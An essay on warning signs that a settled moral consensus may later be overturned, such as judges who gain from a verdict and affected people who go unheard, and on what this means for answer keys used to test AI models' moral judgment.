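# Warning signs that a moral consensus will be overturned, and their use in testing AI moral judges

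## Settled moral cases and why some of them fail

A moral consensus is a moral verdict that nearly everyone in a society shares, or at least nearly everyone whose opinion counts there at the time. Most societies have agreed that parents should feed their children, that murder is wrong and, for long stretches of history, that some people may own others. Later generations rejected only the third. Philosophers have asked whether verdicts that were later rejected already differed from the others in some way besides their content while people still believed them. The question now also matters to researchers who test the moral judgment of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because they need moral questions whose answers they already know.

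Moral answers that can be checked independently are hard to find. In *#13 Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath explains the difficulty of recognising a moral expert through a comparison with weather forecasters. We can find out which of two forecasters is better by seeing whether it rains. But when two philosophers with different theories reach different conclusions, we have to use our own moral judgment to decide which of them is right, so the check is not independent. McGrath thinks there is some outside evidence, such as unrest in a society, which is some sign that the society is unjust, but it is much less straightforward than rain.

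The natural way around the problem is to start from cases that nobody seriously disputes. A settled case is a moral question whose answer people treat as known, and which can therefore be used to test a judge. The list of verdicts on such cases is the answer key, and an agreement test scores a moral judge, human or artificial, by how often it matches the key. A hospital could test candidates for its ethics committee this way, and AI researchers usually use a similar method. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. It found that 52 of them compare the models' judgments with a reference standard, which may come from crowdworkers or experts. Only 10 use the looser standard of whether a verdict falls within reasonable bounds.

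*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models on 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral test questions. The researchers asked three people to judge each scenario and used the majority answer as the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched it on 88 or 89% of the items, about as often as the human annotators agreed with one another. The researchers treat the majority answer as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth. This is easy to forget when reading the scores, which count every disagreement against the model, whether it misread the scenario or noticed something the annotators had missed.

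The second possibility becomes serious when the answer key contains mistakes. Suppose a Roman magistrate had written the key, and one case concerned a master who sells a slave's child. The key would have said that the master did nothing wrong. A conformist judge, which repeats the current consensus on every case, would have earned full marks, while a judge with better moral insight would have lost a mark for being right. The magistrate would not have been foolish to deduct that mark, because, as McGrath told Pierson and Gibert, when many otherwise good people do something, that is some evidence that it is not wrong, and moral reformers have to argue against this evidence.

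Grading a model's reasons can reveal disagreements that grading only its verdicts would miss. Machidon and colleagues found that models often gave the majority answer while citing different moral principles from the annotators. But grading reasons also requires a standard, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) points out that two recent tests of moral reasoning still rely on a human standard of correctness. One of them compares how a model identifies and weighs the morally relevant features of a case with how ethicists do it.

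If an examiner used only the safest cases, the answer key would contain few mistakes, but almost anybody would pass, so the test would reveal little about who is an unusually good judge. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, observes that hardly anyone is ignorant of the moral presumptions against deceiving and injuring people, or of the one in favour of keeping promises, and that a moral expert must therefore know significantly more than this. To separate good judges from ordinary ones, the examiner needs cases where the consensus is less secure.

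Snoswell and colleagues instead object to answer keys because reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, and there may be no single correct answer. That is a good reason to leave contested questions out, but the remaining questions can still include some on which nearly everybody agrees and is wrong.

Snoswell and colleagues point out that developers can use a good evaluation to train the next model. A model trained this way may learn to repeat mistaken verdicts in the answer key. A similar worry motivates *ProgressGym* (2024), a project that uses nine centuries of text and 18 historical language models to study how moral views change. Its premise is that existing methods of aligning AI adopt the moral blind spots of their time, and that AI's influence on people could then lock those blind spots in.

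### Changed, mistaken and unstable

A reversed consensus is a moral consensus that the same society, or its successors, later rejected. A durable consensus is one that has survived long and open challenge. Both terms describe what happened to a verdict, and neither implies that the verdict was right or wrong. It is easy to infer that a consensus was wrong because people gave it up, and then that it was bound to fall, so it helps to keep three questions separate. Whether a consensus changed is a historical question, whether it was mistaken is a moral one, and whether it was unstable depends on how it would have held up under pressure.

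Slavery shows how long a mistaken verdict can last. The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) points out in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that the Romans of two thousand years ago congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, while still keeping slaves. As late as 1861, the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery if the states had ratified it. The American consensus had broken up long before then, but acceptance of slavery had lasted through most of recorded history, and anyone who took age as proof of soundness would have trusted it. Rome also shows why the definition of a consensus mentions only the people whose opinion counted, since nobody there asked the slaves.

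Sound verdicts can be lost as well. Clear examples are harder to find, partly because the people who tell the history usually hold the later view and so call the change progress. Torture is perhaps the best candidate. European states abolished judicial torture one after another in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and many educated Europeans came to regard the matter as closed. In the 1930s and 1940s, the police of Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union tortured prisoners on a large scale, with official permission. The example is imperfect because both governments largely hid the torture, which suggests that some of the old verdict survived. But it had lost much of its influence over the people who ran those states, and few would now argue that the abolitionists were wrong.

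Instability is harder to see than either of these. An unstable consensus would give way if people met those it harms, learned the facts, or heard the case against it argued in public, but it may last for centuries if none of this happens. A quick collapse is evidence that a consensus was unstable, but only weak evidence that it was wrong. McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that public opinion about same-sex couples shifted fast during the 1990s, which she attributed more to popular public figures coming out as gay than to any argument. Most readers will think that opinion moved in the right direction, but admiration for famous people could presumably also move a society towards a worse verdict.

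Calling a consensus mistaken assumes that a whole society can be wrong about morality. Moral relativists deny this, and Williams says he is writing mainly for fellow moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths a society can miss. Other readers can take "mistaken" to mean that the society would reject the verdict after fuller information and reflection, though a mistaken consensus is then hard to distinguish from an unstable one. The underlying mistake may be factual rather than moral. Williams compares an antisemite who thinks that genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, which is a false moral belief, with another who thinks that all Jews belong to a conspiracy to overthrow civilisation, which is a false factual belief. He considers neither much guiltier than the other.

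### Errors that nobody has found yet

These mistakes matter to someone testing a moral judge today mainly if societies are still making them, and Williams argues that they probably are. He claims that present-day Western societies, and the United States in particular, are likely to be guilty of what he calls a moral catastrophe, meaning serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of the society share responsibility. He does not try to identify the catastrophe, but he gives two arguments that it exists.

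One argument is an induction from other societies. He thinks nearly all of them practised systematic discrimination, fought unnecessary wars or routinely permitted torture, and that many of the people involved sincerely believed they were acting well. He thinks people today are in much the same position, since they can see how far their values have come but not how far they still have to go. He adds that the first generation to get everything right will most likely have had parents who got nearly everything right. His own generation was the first to find its values commonsensical, and its parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

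Williams admits that he is not a historian and that his view of how sincere past wrongdoers were is largely an impression. The induction also judges earlier societies by present values, which are themselves in doubt, but this does not make present values any safer. Either they are correct and most earlier societies went badly wrong without noticing, or they are already wrong. The induction would be weaker if there were a reason to think that present-day verdicts come from a better process than earlier ones did, such as one with wider education or freer criticism. There may be such a reason, but it needs to be argued for.

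The other argument is that there are very many ways to go wrong. A society can be mistaken about who has moral standing, about what is good or bad for them, about duties such as keeping promises, about how to weigh one person's claims against another's, about punishment, about which distant suffering it must relieve, and about what it owes to future people. Suppose that someone is 95% confident, on each of 15 independent points, that current practice is not catastrophically wrong. The probability that it is acceptable on all of them is then

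0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46,

so it is more likely than not that at least one is a catastrophe, even though each looks safe taken alone.

The figure depends heavily on its inputs. With 99% confidence on each point, the chance of having no errors rises to about 86%, and the list would need 69 points before the odds became even. The figure also depends on whether the errors are independent. Williams notes that some of the possible errors exclude each other (a society cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently), which raises the chance of error. Fifteen mutually exclusive errors at 5% each would give a 75% chance that one of them is real. He says less about the opposite case. If the errors tend to occur together because they all come from one bad assumption, the chance of any error could fall as low as 5%, although a society that had one would then have many. He regards his numbers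 as very conservative, since the true list is surely longer than 15 and some items deserve more than 5%. That seems fair for the issues he has in mind.

People already disagree about many of those issues, such as abortion and the rate of imprisonment, and no sensible examiner would put them in an answer key. Each settled case should have a lower probability of error. But a key may contain hundreds of items, and Williams also allows for errors on questions that nobody has yet raised, which would look exactly like settled cases to people at the time.

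Erring on the side of caution will not fix the answer key either, because often no verdict is safe whichever moral view turns out to be true. On moral standing, Williams points out that a society may be wronging fetuses by permitting abortion, or wronging pigs, of which the United States slaughters a hundred million a year. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter morally, the society may instead be wronging the million or so women a year who carry accidental pregnancies to term because their culture taught them that they should.

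### Looking at how a verdict came about

An argument that some verdicts are wrong is of limited use to an examiner who cannot tell which ones. Markers are meant to help identify them. A marker is a feature of how people formed or maintained a consensus that someone has proposed as a sign that the consensus will or should be overturned. An examiner can look for such a feature without first deciding whether the verdict is true. For example, a historian can establish, without taking a view on the morality of slavery, that slaveholders profited from it and kept enslaved people from testifying in court.

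More broadly, the social conditions under which people form moral beliefs may affect how reliable those beliefs are. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) raises the possibility that a whole society is morally mistaken and builds its mistakes into its technology. It cites the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who holds that certain institutions and social practices lower the risk of systematic moral error. If he is right, the absence of those institutions and practices should be a warning sign that a society's moral consensus may be mistaken.

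Philosophers have proposed four signs that a settled moral verdict will be overturned. First, the people who reach the verdict, or have the power to enforce it, gain from it. Second, those whose interests it helps or harms are not heard, or are heard but given no weight. Third, the verdict rests on false factual beliefs about the people or animals it harms. Fourth, those who hold the verdict choose not to find out things that would make it hard to keep, which philosophers call affected ignorance ("affected" here means deliberately chosen).

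None of these is proof of error. Shopkeepers gain from the verdict that theft is wrong, and nobody consults thieves about it.

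## Judges who gain from the verdict

An old legal maxim says that nobody should judge their own case. John Stuart Mill applied a similar idea to whole societies in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that wherever one class is dominant, "a large portion of the morality of the country emanates from its class interests" and from its feelings of superiority. His examples include the moral rules between Spartans and Helots (the subject people who farmed Sparta's land), planters and slaves, nobles and commoners, and men and women.

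Mill did not think these people were lying. He observed that the rules of any age look self-evident to those who live by them, and that nobody admits to himself that his standard of judgment is his own liking. If that is right, a slaveholder's sincerity is little evidence that he was right about slavery, because self-interest would have made him just as sincere if he was wrong.

Mill attributes only part of a society's morality to the interests of its ruling class. He also lists superstition, envy and servility towards rulers and gods among the sources of moral feeling, and he grants that the general interests of society have had a large share in shaping it. He does not trust people merely because they lack power, since he thinks the prevailing morality often shows an impatient dislike of superiority where a ruling class has fallen or become unpopular. His account therefore gives a reason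 to suspect some verdicts but does not identify which ones.

### A screen on moral evidence

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls looked for principles for settling conflicts of interest. He proposed collecting the moral judgments of reliable people as data and finding principles that would reproduce them, but he thought the judgments needed screening first.

Part of the screen concerns the judge. A competent judge has at least normal intelligence and knows the ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case. He is reasonable, which includes being willing to reconsider and trying to allow for his own prejudices. He also understands the conflicting interests sympathetically, so that he can weigh each as carefully as if it were his own.

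The rest of the screen concerns the conditions under which the judge reaches a particular judgment. Rawls calls a judgment "considered" if it meets seven of them:

1. The judge is safe from the foreseeable consequences of the decision, such as punishment for deciding one way.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from it in any immediate and personal way.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and fairly easy one.
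4. The judge has inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair opportunity to put their side.
5. The judge feels certain of the answer.
6. Competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
7. The judge did not get the answer by consciously applying ethical principles.

Rawls included the first two because fear and partiality are known obstacles to a just decision. The last prevents circular reasoning, since nobody can fairly test a principle against judgments made by applying it. Some of the conditions suit his purpose better than an examiner's. For instance, he excludes hypothetical cases, which would rule out most of the scenarios researchers invent to test AI models. Section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives a shorter version, which sets aside judgments people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand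 to gain one way or the other.

Rawls was careful not to define competent judges by their conclusions. If he had chosen people because they already held the right principles, their agreement would have been no evidence for those principles. An examiner who picks experts because they give the accepted answers, and then cites them in support of those answers, makes the mistake Rawls avoided.

The Roman magistrate who wrote an answer key in the last section would fail this screen if he owned slaves, because he would gain from the verdict and no slave would have argued the other side. He would still have felt certain, and many colleagues would have agreed with him. A consensus consists mostly of certainty and agreement, and Rawls gives these weight only when the other conditions also hold.

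A Roman who owned no slaves and never expected to is a harder case. He passes Rawls's second condition because he had no immediate and personal gain, but he may have enjoyed cheap bread and the comfort of ranking above somebody, so Mill's worry about class feeling still applies to him. We could widen the condition to include any benefit a person gets from belonging to a group, but then hardly any free person in a slave society would count as disinterested, and we would have almost no data left. Rawls has a partial answer. He says ideologies violate his criteria by reserving moral knowledge for some race, class or institution. A society that consults only free men does this, even if each of them stands to gain very little.

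### When the people who lose also agree

Defenders of a hierarchy can reply that the people at the bottom accept it too. If so, the charge of self-interest is much weaker, because the verdict does not rest only on those who gain from it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (not the Evan Williams of the previous section) gave a reason for discounting this kind of agreement in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). Under his "critical theory principle", people's acceptance of a justification does not count if it was produced by the same coercive power that the justification is supposed to support. He thought the principle sound but hard to apply, because someone has to decide what "produced" means.

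In *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams argues that a belief is not discredited just because powerful people caused it. Teachers have power over pupils, many of whom are in the classroom only because they have to be, yet what pupils learn there is often true. Williams asks instead whether the people who hold a belief would give it up if they properly understood how they had come to hold it.

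In early nineteenth-century England, it was widely accepted that a wife ought to obey her husband. The law gave husbands control of most of their wives' property and earnings, and men filled Parliament, the courts and the clergy. Suppose a wife believes that this arrangement is basically just. Bernard Williams's account of how such a person might change her mind, which he admits is tidier than life, would go roughly like this. She notices that she believes in the arrangement only because her father, her clergyman and others with authority over her taught her to. She then sees that their authority comes from the arrangement itself, so using it to justify the arrangement would be circular. She looks for an independent reason to trust them, but finds that they belong to the party that benefits, which explains well enough why they believe in their own authority. If they would have taught her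 the same thing whether or not it was true, their teaching gives her no reason to believe it. Her mother's agreement does not help much if her mother learned it the same way.

A girl might learn at school that it is wrong to hit smaller children. The adults who teach her this have power over her and get a quieter classroom as a result. She can discover both facts and still keep the belief, because by then she knows what being hit is like.

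The test depends on what else we let people believe while they reflect. If the wife keeps all her current beliefs, almost any belief will pass, since she also believes that clergymen are wise. If we give her a modern critic's beliefs, the result will just be the critic's opinion. Bernard Williams proposes starting from her own beliefs and letting her question them one at a time. This seems right, but a historian studying someone who has died has to guess how that long questioning would have gone.

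An arrangement may benefit the powerful without their power being the reason other people accept it, and Bernard Williams warns that critics who simply assume a causal link beg the question. Power may not explain why Britons tolerated the slave trade, for example. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Agnes Tam argues that many Britons arguably understood slavery to be wrong long before the abolitionist movement began in 1787, and that shared expectations about what Britons do, more than interest, kept them from acting. She is disputing the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that power over others biases moral reasoning. If Tam is right, the public already judged the trade to be wrong, so interest had not corrupted its moral verdict.

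Bernard Williams designed his test to show when a system is unjust, whereas an examiner wants to know whether a verdict is true. Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, adapts the idea to a purpose closer to the examiner's. His example is the belief that "father knows best", held by people whose patriarchal family raised them to believe it. Rossi's objection concerns reliability and does not depend on assuming that patriarchy is unfair. We cannot reasonably expect people to judge their own affairs as accurately as other judges would, so a belief that they have spread in their own favour is poorly supported.

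### Why careful reflection may not help

Careful reflection may not remove the effects of interest on moral judgment. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls describes reflective equilibrium, a method in which we compare our judgments about cases with general principles and revise both until they fit together. In *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, Haslanger (2020) argues that this method risks a bias towards the status quo when ideology shapes a society.

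For Haslanger, ideology consists of shared meanings and habits, rather than false beliefs, that tell people how to behave and that organise them unjustly or hide something valuable from them. People who are fluent in such habits follow them without being forced, and may not notice that there is anything to judge. She quotes Adam Smith's remark that in Scotland even the poorest respectable man needed leather shoes to appear in public without shame, while a woman of the same rank could go barefoot, and asks why the rule differed. A Scot of the time could have answered a question about decent dress with complete certainty and no personal stake, and the answer would have met Rawls's second condition.

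Someone who starts from judgments like these and looks for principles that fit them is likely to arrive at principles that approve of existing practice. Adding facts may not help if the method admits only undisputed facts, because the same upbringing affects which facts people dispute. Haslanger accepts reflective equilibrium in its broadest form, which takes in everything we believe, including our science and history. She objects to the narrower version, which fits moral judgments to moral principles with the help of a few uncontroversial facts. The broad version can include facts about who gained from a verdict and how people came to accept it.

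She thinks we can know that slavery is wrong without a moral theory, and that moral theories have to rely on judgments like this. But an examiner can't tell from this which other common judgments are equally secure.

### Experiments on self-serving judgment

Psychologists and economists have tested how easily a stake in the outcome affects people's sense of what is fair. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a 1997 paper by Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, reviews one series of experiments. Students read the file of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist, injured in a collision with a car, was claiming $100,000. The experimenters randomly assigned each student to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side. They asked all the students to guess what a judge had awarded after reading the same file, with a small bonus for accuracy, and to say what settlement would be fair. In one of the studies, students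 on the plaintiff's side predicted an award about $14,500 higher on average than students on the defendant's side did, and their figure for a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher.

Another study in the series varied when the students learned which side they were on. When they learned it before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. This suggests that much of the distortion happens while people take in the facts, before they start to argue. Warning people about the bias did little to remove it. This casts doubt on Rawls's hope that a reasonable judge can allow for his own prejudices, and supports his separate ban on personal gain.

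The gain can also belong to someone the judge represents. Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier findings that lawyers and law students tend to make self-serving judgments of fairness when they represent a client. They tested whether people who dislike ambiguity are more prone to this by giving 468 law students from twelve American law schools a simulated injury case, again assigning the sides at random.

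For *Self-Interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Actions* (2014), the psychologists Konrad Bocian and Bogdan Wojciszke ran three experiments in which people watched somebody else break a rule or cheat for gain. Observers generally judged this immoral, but they were much more lenient when they profited from it themselves. The leniency seemed to come from liking the cheater. Observers who profited liked him more, and when the experimenters gave them a reason to dislike him, the leniency disappeared.

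The experimenters assigned the stakes at random, so we can be fairly confident that the stakes caused the difference. Outside the laboratory, it is much harder to rule out that people's moral views influenced which positions they ended up in. The effects also appeared within a single session and for small sums, whereas a planter had far more at stake throughout his life.

The experiments support the claim that interest affects how people see the facts and whom they excuse. They give less support to Mill's stronger claim that interest creates the moral rules themselves, which would need historical evidence. The students in the lawsuit shared a moral standard, roughly that a careless driver should pay for the harm he does, and disagreed about how it applied. Nothing in the experiment made them adopt a new standard. The observers who profited from cheating became more lenient about one cheat,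 but did not conclude that cheating is right in general.

Individual biases may also cancel out. In the lawsuit, the plaintiff's side and the defendant's side erred in opposite directions, and an average of the two might have been quite sensible. The same would happen in a society where people on both sides of a question have a say. If only the side that gains is consulted, its errors all go in the same direction, and adding more judges does not remove them. This is probably the best reason to take a small laboratory bias seriously in a large population, though the effect depends as much on who is left out as on who profits.

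### Interest in true verdicts, and the genetic fallacy

One objection to this marker is that, as with shopkeepers and theft, the judges may gain from a verdict that is true. Enslaved people gained from the verdict that slavery is wrong, and nobody should trust it less for that reason. If any benefit to the judges were enough to raise suspicion, the marker would flag most of morality, including the ban on murder. (Some of the verdicts that have lasted also serve the people who made them.)

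The marker works better if it is limited to cases where the people who gain do so at someone else's expense and can enforce the verdict. The ban on murder is then no longer suspect, and neither is the slaves' own verdict, since slaves could not enforce it. Some sound verdicts are still suspect. Parents, for example, have authority over small children and find it convenient, but they are surely right that a three-year-old should not decide when to cross the road.

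The other objection is that using the marker commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief because of where it came from. A planter may believe for selfish reasons that free trade makes nations richer, and the belief may still be true. Bernard Williams takes the objection seriously and agrees that a belief is not discredited merely because somebody's power caused it.

The objection works against anyone who infers that a verdict is false because the judges gained. It does not work against someone who concludes only that their agreement is weak evidence, as a simple calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that a disinterested judge would endorse a verdict 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. If we began by thinking the verdict as likely to be true as false, the judge's endorsement should raise our confidence to

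0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 75%.

Now take a judge who gains from the verdict, and who would endorse it 95% of the time if it were true and 85% of the time if it were false. This endorsement raises our confidence only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%.

About ten such judges would have to agree to provide as much evidence as one disinterested judge, and even that assumes they err independently, which is unlikely when they share the same interest. Their agreement never counts against the verdict, but it should barely change our confidence in it, so we have to rely on whatever other reasons there are.

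Those other reasons are sometimes good, as they are for keeping toddlers out of the road, but sometimes they give the verdict little support. Bernard Williams says the justifications for racial and sexual hierarchy are all false, or irrelevant by everyone's standards. He adds that it is easy to explain why the dominant group accepted them, and that the acceptance of the dominated is an easy case for his critical theory principle. Interest and power explain why so many people agreed, but Williams still needs his claim about the justifications themselves to show that those people were wrong.

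## Affected people who were not heard

Roman magistrates agreed about slavery without asking any slaves. Even if none of the magistrates had gained from slavery, their agreement would have been weak evidence that they were right, because the people most likely to notice a mistake took no part. Similarly, the American philosopher John Dewey wrote that the wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, though the shoemaker may be the better judge of how to mend it. If all the shoemakers in a town agreed that its shoes were comfortable, that would be weak evidence that they were.

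The claim is that a verdict deserves less trust if the people it harms had no chance to show what it does to them or to say what is wrong with it. This does not mean that they should decide the verdict. Thieves, for example, should not have a veto over the law of theft.

### Anderson's study of American abolition

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan who follows Dewey, has made the most detailed historical case for this marker. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she asks how we can tell whether a change in norms was progress without assuming that our own norms are right. She proposes looking at how the change happened. If a society changed its norms by learning something, for example by reducing a bias or trying out a new way of living, that is a reason to think the new norms are better.

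Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, applies this approach to the abolition of slavery in the United States. White abolitionists used much the same methods that moral philosophers use now, and she argues that the methods did little to change the minds of slavery's defenders.

Abolitionists often appealed to the Golden Rule. Slavery's defenders accepted the rule but said that it left differences of rank in place. By their reasoning, a judge who would hate to go to prison may still sentence a thief, and a master could claim to follow the rule if he treated his slaves as he would want a master to treat him. Abolitionists also argued that all human beings are equal before God. Defenders agreed that souls are equal, but cited the New Testament's instruction that slaves obey their masters. These shared principles did little to settle the dispute because the two sides disagreed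 about what they required of slaveholders.

Other abolitionists asked slaveholders to imagine being enslaved. A planter could reply that he would hate it, but that Africans were different. In the Prindle Institute podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson gives a more general reason to expect little from such exercises, which she calls "simulated deliberation". People often regret real decisions that they made carefully and with full information, so they should trust their imagined decisions even less, especially about situations they never expect to face.

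Anderson thinks reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists either, because white people on both sides shared many authoritarian, biblical and racist assumptions.

Even thinkers who opposed slavery could misjudge what slaves were owed. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted to end slavery so gradually that most children born into it in his day would have remained slaves for decades. He feared that immediate emancipation would wreck the economy and ruin the owners. Yet he thought women should have equal rights at once. Anderson told the Prindle Institute that this difference reveals a bias, since Condorcet recognised that both groups' rights were being violated but accepted a long delay only for slaves. That is plausible, but Condorcet may have thought that giving women the vote carried no comparable economic risk.

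In Anderson's account, the actions and words of enslaved and free Black people achieved more than these arguments could alone. Slaveholders had argued at length that slaves were happier than northern wage workers, because an owner would not turn them out when the price of cotton fell. But slaves kept escaping to the North, and no free workers went south to become slaves. Slaves who stayed also resisted, by leaving the plantation without a pass, breaking tools, and killing and eating their owners' pigs. Former slaves such as Frederick Douglass published accounts of their lives, from which northern readers learned things about slavery that no planter would have told them.

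Anderson calls this kind of activity contention. It includes complaining about the rules, demanding new ones, and behaving in ways that stop the old ones from working normally. She compares it to the blind trials that scientists use to guard against wishful thinking. Neither method guarantees a true result, but we should have more confidence in conclusions that people reach by using them.

The escapes make it very hard to believe that slaves were content, a claim many defenders of slavery relied on. Escapes alone do not show that slavery was unjust, because prisoners also escape when they can, and few people conclude from this that all prisons are wrong.

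Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) is perhaps stronger evidence. It compares how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States worked out what free labour would mean after emancipation. Many officials and abolitionists expected former slaves to keep working on plantations for wages, while many former slaves wanted their own land and control over their own time. Anderson concludes that in all three countries the freed people's participation won them more freedom than they would have had under the moral arguments of many white abolitionists. If she is right, even sympathetic outsiders had underestimated what freedom required, and the freed people helped to correct them.

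### Speaking without a hearing

A society can let people speak and still disregard what they say. Yaure (2018), in *Deliberation and Emancipation*, finds this complaint in the writings of Douglass and Martin Delany, another Black abolitionist. Defenders of white supremacy treated it as an open question whether Black people belonged to the moral community. They could then say that letting a Black speaker take part as an equal would assume that Black people did belong. This excluded Black people from deciding the question and left it to people who had power over them. Yaure argues that this attitude affected even some abolitionist organisations.

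In a speech on 5 July 1852, Douglass told a mostly white audience that he would not argue that slavery was wrong, because everyone already knew it. Yaure reads this as a deliberate strategy, since offering proof that he was a man would have meant accepting that the matter was in doubt. Delany was more pessimistic and thought that white listeners would treat even a refusal to argue as another premise to assess.

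An examiner who looks for this marker therefore needs to check whether the affected people's evidence was considered, as well as whether they gave any. For example, a slave has not been heard if a court lets him testify but instructs the jury to disregard testimony from slaves.

### Conditions for a good moral conversation

The philosopher Philip Kitcher describes a proper hearing as an ideal conversation that meets three conditions. It is inclusive, so it considers the point of view of everyone the problem affects. It is informed, so nobody relies on false beliefs about the facts. The participants are mutually engaged, meaning they try to understand one another's wishes and look for an outcome they can all live with. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Kitcher intends real people to use this method, and thinks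 moral progress would have been faster if they had.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had earlier proposed a stricter principle. He held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the consequences and side effects of people generally following it, and prefer them to those of the known alternatives. He wanted people to discuss this together, because someone who works out alone what others would accept can easily misjudge their interests. Condorcet's plan for the slaves illustrates this danger.

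Habermas's principle seems to give everyone affected by a norm a veto, and hardly any norm would survive if refusal were enough to defeat it. Abolition also affected slaveholders, and most of them did not accept it. White southerners organised on a large scale against desegregation in the 1950s.

The usual reply is that an objection counts only if the objector could offer it to others as equals. In John Rawls's version of this requirement, which Yaure quotes, people who propose terms of cooperation must think it reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens, and not because somebody dominates or manipulates them. A slaveholder fails this requirement because he would not accept slavery for himself, and a thief fails it if he wants the police to protect his own belongings. The requirement also excludes agreement produced by power, as Bernard Williams's critical theory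 test was meant to do.

I think this reply works, but it makes the marker less neutral, because whoever applies it has to assume that the parties are moral equals. A Roman magistrate would have rejected that assumption. But whether the people harmed by a verdict were able to object is still a historical question.

The condition of mutual engagement can also exclude affected people. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, points to a tension between including everybody and requiring participants to be virtuous. Somebody who has suffered a serious wrong may be angry and unwilling to sympathise with those who committed it. If the others exclude her for this, they lose someone they particularly needed to hear.

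### Missing information and missing challenge

Leaving affected people out of a discussion can cause two problems. The judges may not know what their verdict does to the people it harms, or there may be nobody who can make them answer an objection. We can tell these problems apart by imagining that the judges receive a full and accurate report. If it would change their minds, they lacked information; otherwise, better information was not enough.

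John Newton, the English clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", had worked in the slave trade and seen how it treated people. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes a lecture in which Anderson uses his life as an example. Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade at the time. Although he had known most of the relevant facts for decades, he looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

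If information from affected people is missing, an examiner can often get it fairly easily, for example by reading testimony or commissioning a survey. It is harder to make up for the lack of a challenge from those people, because people with power can ignore a survey. Anderson told the Prindle Institute that defenders of racial segregation in the American South were happy to let people sit at a table and talk for ever. They gave way when boycotts, strikes and marches disrupted ordinary life, and when television showed northerners the violence of the system. Northern businesses then pressed their southern branches to desegregate because the publicity was hurting them.

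This example also reveals a weakness in Anderson's view. A department store that desegregates to protect its sales has responded to pressure, and pressure can work in favour of bad causes too. The best reply is that contention forces people to pay attention to reasons they could previously ignore, though it does not make those reasons good. One way to check whether people were persuaded or merely gave in is to see whether they keep the new verdict after the pressure stops.

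Being challenged can also make people less willing to listen. Anderson (2022), in *Can We Talk?*, says that people who hear every concern from another group as an attack on their own will resist the facts to avoid shame and blame. She does not reject shaming altogether, but recommends other ways of raising moral concerns. So when a verdict's defenders hold firm against a challenge, that does not show the verdict survived a fair test, because they may just have stopped listening.

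### Tests for scientific consensus

Philosophers of science face a similar question about when agreement among experts is evidence of truth. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that we should trust a consensus when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gives three conditions that together make this likely:

- The members of the group share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by what they agree on.
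- Several different kinds of evidence support the conclusion, and the group is not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- The group is socially diverse.

The last two correspond roughly to the two faults above, ignoring evidence and lacking critics. Miller uses an imaginary case to show why he needs both. In it, scientists agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and many kinds of study support them. We then discover that tobacco companies helped pay for every study. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the companies' influence now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. To trust the agreement, we would want researchers without such ties to reach the same conclusion.

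Miller uses the term "epistemic misfortune" for cases where people seem justified in their beliefs but are systematically misled and have little chance of correcting the mistake by themselves. A shared prejudice can mislead them in this way, as can several different biases that happen to favour the same error. For example, for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies were selling antacids. To help overturn the consensus, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria in 1984 and cured himself with antibiotics.

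People can support the same moral consensus for different reasons. A northern merchant might have tolerated slavery because he traded in cotton, a minister because he feared splitting his church, and a labourer because he did not want freed slaves to compete for his job. But none of them was a slave, and variety among the judges is little protection if it leaves out the people who bear the harm.

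A consensus that fails Miller's conditions may still be true, just as a verdict may be correct even when its judges gain from it. Miller also treats the conditions as matters of degree, which applies well to morality.

Peter Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes a simpler test, meant to identify scientific claims that will last forever. The relevant scientific community must be large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact. Vickers says that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. But the diversity requirement excludes much of the earlier history of science, when European men made up most of the profession, so there are fewer old cases in which the test could have failed.

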